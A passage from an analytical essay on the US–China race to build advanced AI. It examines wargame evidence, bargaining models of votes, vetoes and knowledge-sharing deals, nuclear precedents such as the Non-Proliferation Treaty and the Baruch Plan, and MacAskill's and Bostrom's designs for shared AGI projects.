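The evidence about the games is also fairly weak. Three facilitators, all co-authors of the paper, pooled their recollections and had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Phrases such as "quite a few" reflect their impressions rather than counts. They found that teams playing China usually behaved more predictably than teams playing the United States, but this may show how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government. They also found that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

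The games are better evidence of how situations affect behavior than of what players prefer. Many of the players wanted AI developers to be careful, and some worked on this professionally, yet none held back when they had the choice. If people like that race once they have a rival and a goal, then racing by a real company is weak evidence that its managers want to be first for its own sake. The games also suggest that appointing cautious people to run a company or a ministry may not be enough to stop a race.

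The facilitators also became more worried about war and more willing to accept China winning the race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. Coming second seemed tolerable to them if they could trust such a guarantee. They had already spent years thinking about AI catastrophe, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a cabinet would feel.

Facilitators could learn more about how much rank matters by telling half the groups that a team wins only if it finishes first, and the other half that any team wins if it ends with a secure share of the AI's benefits. If both halves raced equally often, distrust or the structure of the game would be the more likely cause of the racing. If the second half made and kept more agreements, the wish to be first would matter more, though only as a goal the designers had given the players.

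## Agreements that parties who care about rank might accept

Rivals can bargain separately over votes, vetoes, titles, territory and technical knowledge, so their options aren't limited to sole control, parity and subordination. A party that would refuse an equal share of everything might accept a large share of what it cares about most. The right offer depends largely on whether the party fears subordination or wants to be first.

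### Votes, vetoes and limits

A party that mainly fears subordination puts a high value on parity, v, so it should accept equal shares if it expects them to last. If two principals have equal votes over a shared AI, neither can change anything without the other, so each in effect has a veto. With three members, any two can outvote the third. In a group larger than two, such a party should therefore care more about having a veto than about its number of votes, because it could lose every vote even with a 49% share, and a veto would let it stop anything that threatens it.

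A written veto protects a party only while the others respect it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests building vetoes into the hardware. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and send regular signed messages to the data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed four messages, they would keep running unless at least six countries withheld theirs. Two rivals could instead require messages from both, which would give each a veto. The host country might still remove the device that checks the messages or copy the AI to a data center without one, so the others would need inspectors too.

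Equal limits have worked for nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991 and cut their deployed warheads to about 6,000 each. Stafford and Trager (2022), in the preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution*, explain that extra warheads add little once a country can destroy its enemy. They think an AI race is more like the race for the first bomb, in which nearly finishing was worth little compared with finishing. Limits on AI would have to stop both sides before they finish, and a little hidden work could matter far more than a few hidden warheads.

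### Giving more than one party a first place

Parity won't satisfy a party that wants to be first, but an agreement may be able to let each party lead in a different field. Suppose two states care only about leading, so v is 0 for both. State A puts 70% of the value of leading on military AI and 30% on commercial AI, and state B does the reverse. If each leads in the field it cares about more, both get 0.7, compared with an expected 0.5 from an even lottery over who leads in both fields.

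Countries already look for fields in which they can lead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. They proposed landing on the Moon and building a global satellite communications network, a technology in which the United States was already ahead. But Kennedy was trying to beat the Soviet Union, and the two countries had not agreed to lead in different fields.

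An agreement to divide fields among the parties lasts only if a lead in one field doesn't bring a lead in the others. Superintelligence would probably violate that condition, because it could speed up research in every field. Dividing the world into regions has the same weakness, since a state with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't have to stay within its own region.

Titles are easier to separate from power. When OpenAI's founders argued in 2017 over who would be chief executive, a contract that gave Musk the title but permanently limited his votes might have satisfied everyone. It would have failed if he wanted the power that usually comes with the title.

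Rivals could also take turns in charge. A party that cares only about leading would value leading half the time at 0.5, the same as a 50% chance of always leading. But with four-year terms, and each year worth 5% less than the one before, going first is worth 0.55 and going second 0.45, so the parties could toss a coin for the first turn.

Rotating leadership might suit two rivals with different fears if the party waiting its turn kept a veto. Suppose a rank-seeking state values leading on these terms at 0.9 and waiting at 0.15, for an average of about 0.53. A state that fears subordination might value them at 0.85 and 0.7, for an average of about 0.78. Both would prefer this to an even lottery. But whoever is in charge when the AI becomes powerful enough to dominate the world may refuse to step down. Rotation also cannot settle who gets the credit for building it first.

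### Shares that follow the present order of power

A leader might also accept a narrow majority. The value of parity, v, applies only to exactly equal shares, so a government that hates a tie might still be happy with a narrow win. Suppose it values parity at 0.3 and a 52% share at 0.8, while its rival, which fears subordination, values a 48% share with a veto at 0.75. Both would much prefer this split to an even lottery. If both want to be first, the split fails because only one can have the 52%.

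Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network, gave its members votes according to how much they were expected to use the network. Under its first agreements, signed in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay but not block them.

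The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. MacAskill and Hadshar think it chose partners largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled that. A wish for prestige can favor sharing when the prestige depends on others joining willingly. The United States also accepted that its lead would shrink. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40%, and the American company that managed the system had to hand over the job. This is a useful precedent, but the United States might be much less willing to give up a majority in a project that could decide who dominates the world.

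### Sharing knowledge instead of paying a rival

A leader might promise a rival a minority share and later break its word. Stafford and Trager look for a bargain that the weaker side can enforce by itself. In their model, two states can research AI in each of many periods, and one starts ahead. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery, but it can also cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery is worth more to a state if its rival doesn't have it. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

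Without a deal the two states race, although a laggard may give up if it falls far enough behind. The deal that avoids the race has four parts:

1. The laggard stops its research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. The leader doesn't share the discovery that turns out to be transformative AI.
4. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

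The leader is then sure to be first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge for free. The arrangement also reduces accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives designs that have already worked.

Because the gap doesn't grow, the laggard can resume the race as effectively in the tenth year as in the first, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

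Cash is different, because a leader that pays a laggard to stop research keeps moving further ahead. Suppose the laggard would give up any race once it was five discoveries behind, so the leader could then safely stop paying. A laggard that was four behind would know that the leader's next discovery would end the payments, so it would resume the race while it still had a chance. The leader would expect this and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two can't agree on even a first payment. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Cash can still work in some cases, such as when discoveries are so rare that the payments would last a long time.

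Sharing knowledge works only if both sides would rather keep the deal than race. In Stafford and Trager's main example, that happens at just one gap:

| Gap between the states | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Would the leader keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Yes | No |

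The example assumes that research produces a discovery 40% of the time and that each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Under these assumptions, a laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up.

The leader keeps the deal only when the laggard is close enough that losing the race after a breach is a serious risk. A discovery earns the leader 0.9 per period if it withholds it and 0.45 if it shares it. With each period worth 5% less than the one before, withholding one discovery gains the leader about 8.6 in the long run. If the laggard were too far behind to win, the race would reduce the leader's payoff by about 6.4, partly because of the laggard's accidents and partly because the laggard would learn slightly faster on its own than under the deal. The leader would therefore gain more than it lost by breaking the deal.

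Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier. If losing the race to transformative AI lowers a party's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, a laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always break it. A leader that strongly dislikes coming second has more reason to keep sharing, while a laggard that feels the same way has less reason to accept the deal. The deal therefore suits a leader that cares a lot about staying first and a laggard that doesn't much mind being second.

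The middle range exists only when ordinary AI discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth very little, a developer or state that is far behind gives up with or without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no gap is large enough to prevent a race.

Stafford and Trager also tested the deal when one side couldn't monitor the other. A laggard could do secret research, but it would be duplicating work the leader was already sharing, and an accident might expose it. In some cases cheating wasn't worth it, especially when transformative AI was far off. If the laggard couldn't see the leader's discoveries, the leader could share one on a fixed schedule. But after a long period without discoveries, the leader might have nothing to share, and the laggard couldn't tell whether the leader was unlucky or cheating.

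The bargain protects the laggard only until transformative AI arrives. If that AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the laggard will have helped bring about its own subordination. A state that expects this should treat losing as extremely bad, which makes the bargain much harder to accept.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager named their solution after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. It does this under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and those with them agreed to share technology for peaceful uses.

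The first draft contained no such exchange. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that nobody should transfer nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between countries with the weapons and countries without them. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, later said they thought the pact "highly discriminatory".

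Some of the objectors had bargaining power, since American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build nuclear weapons within ten years. Starting in 1967, the superpowers revised the treaty to add a duty to help other countries use nuclear energy. The nuclear powers also promised to give up their own weapons eventually, but set no date. Stafford and Trager think these countries fell within their middle range, close enough to a bomb to win concessions but not so close that they refused to stop.

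In 1963 Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers within ten years. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, since many countries relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Swango, a historian whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint, partly because the United States also helped some countries that hadn't signed. But he too reports that many countries said they couldn't join such an unequal system without getting something in return.

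Sharing technology can also spread the danger it is meant to contain. Stafford and Trager cite studies that found countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons after receiving civilian nuclear help, though one of the studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons program less likely. If ordinary AI discoveries also helped a laggard build transformative AI, the leader would have less reason to share them.

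The treaty shows that many governments will formally accept a lower rank in return for practical benefits. But most of them were far weaker than the superpowers and could not have hoped to come first. China is much closer to the United States in AI and can't count on American protection.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to give them up if a system of international control was set up first. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the plan to a United Nations commission in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, control the world's uranium and lead the world in atomic knowledge. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making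 bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Baruch Plan would have created a kind of parity, with no country holding a bomb, but the Soviet Union would first have had to give up its chance of building one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile only after the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. His government instead proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks.

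The order mattered even if both governments wanted the same result. Suppose Soviet leaders thought they had an 80% chance of reaching parity if they built their own bomb, and would otherwise end up subordinate. Leaving aside the cost of an arms race, they should have accepted Baruch's plan only if they were more than 80% sure the United States would disarm at the end. This is true however much they valued parity, because both choices led to either parity or subordination. Before the United States gave up anything, the plan would also have removed their ability to race, whereas Stafford and Trager's bargain preserves it throughout.

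The two governments also disagreed about the veto. Baruch thought it would protect cheats. Soviet officials replied that, without it, the authority would be a trust that the United States controlled through a dependable majority, according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper in that country's National Library. They had some grounds for this, since the commission approved its report on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In November 1946 the Soviet Union accepted permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where it had a veto.

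Fear can explain much of the American position too. According to the official history in OSTI's *international control*, the US government thought Soviet troops threatened Europe while American forces were going home, so it wouldn't give up its atomic bombs without adequate controls. The plan covered only atomic bombs, where the United States led, and left out the Soviet lead in troops.

Baruch acknowledged that a solution would require "apparent sacrifice in pride and in position". A better offer might also have failed. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who had represented the Soviet Union in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin wouldn't have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman wouldn't give up his. Gromyko's account doesn't show whether the two leaders wanted safety or rank.

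### Two designs for a joint AI project

MacAskill models his own proposal on Intelsat. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he suggests that the United States, eight allies and any other countries that wish to join build general AI together and ban large training runs outside the project. He calls the details almost certainly wrong and offers them as a starting point. Votes would follow ownership:

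| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders | 15% in total |
| Countries that follow the rules | 10% in total |
| Countries and companies that buy in | 23% in total |

The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need five of its eight allies, and any four founders could block a decision. The founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass any major decision they agreed on, so everyone else, with 33%, could not block it. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, and it would have no veto even if it bought all the shares on sale.

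The founders would also have ways to stop the United States from seizing the project. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. These measures matter because the United States might have little need for its partners by the time the members renegotiated the treaty, which would happen within five years of building general AI or in 2045, whichever came first.

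Bostrom would rely on ordinary companies instead of a new treaty organization. In one version of his design, a single American company builds general AI and sells shares worldwide, including to rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry far more votes than others. He gives 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share as an illustration. Suppose 80% of the shares had one vote each, 19% had ten and 1% had a thousand:

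| Votes per share | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 6% |
| 10 | 19% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 79% |

A country that owned 20% of the company, all in one-vote shares, would get 20% of the profits but less than 2% of the votes. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, while shares with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI.

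The value of parity helps predict who would accept each design:

| Party | MacAskill's project | Bostrom's company |
|---|---|---|
| United States, v above 0.5 | Would probably accept, because it has more than parity | Would probably accept, because it can still regulate the company |
| United States, v below 0.5 | Would accept if a majority feels like first place | Would accept if hosting the company feels like first place |
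| Rival, v above 0.5 | Would accept only if it trusts the founders or expects to lose a race | Would accept if it wants wealth, but not if it fears attack |
| Rival, v below 0.5 | Would refuse unless it has little chance of winning | Would refuse unless it has little chance of winning |

For an American government with v below 0.5, the choice between joining MacAskill's project and racing depends on what it counts as being first. In the earlier example, a front-runner with a 70% chance of winning valued a contest at 0.53. That front-runner would join the project if it valued leading a coalition at 0.8. It would race if it wanted sole control and valued a majority that its allies could check at only 0.4.

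A rival with poor prospects might join either design. Suppose China valued a secure minority position at 0.6 and thought the founders were 50% likely to honor it. Joining would be worth 0.3 to China, more than the 0.17 the contest was worth in the earlier example, where it had a 30% chance of winning.

Countries that stayed outside MacAskill's proposed project and followed its rules would receive profits, a promise to respect their sovereignty, and access to AI models run elsewhere. Stafford and Trager treat this access as a payment, because it doesn't teach the recipient how to build the technology. A country that stopped its own research in return would fall further behind each year, and the project's founders would have less and less reason to keep their promises. If the founders shared older methods, the country would keep more of its bargaining power, but they might not want to help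 a possible competitor.

The shares Bostrom proposes have the same problem if a rival mainly fears attack, since dividends wouldn't protect it. He accepts that China might pursue its own AI even if it had invested heavily in the American company and trusted the United States to respect its property. He thinks ownership might make such projects less urgent, and could be enough to dissuade a state from racing if racing clearly carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. He notes that even astronomical wealth wouldn't satisfy positional preferences.

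Private ownership could still change whose preferences matter, because ministers, generals and business owners in a rival country could hold shares themselves and would lose money if their government attacked the company or drove it out of business. This might restrain a government whose officials care about wealth, but it would do less to restrain a leader who already has all the money he wants and would give some of it up to be first.
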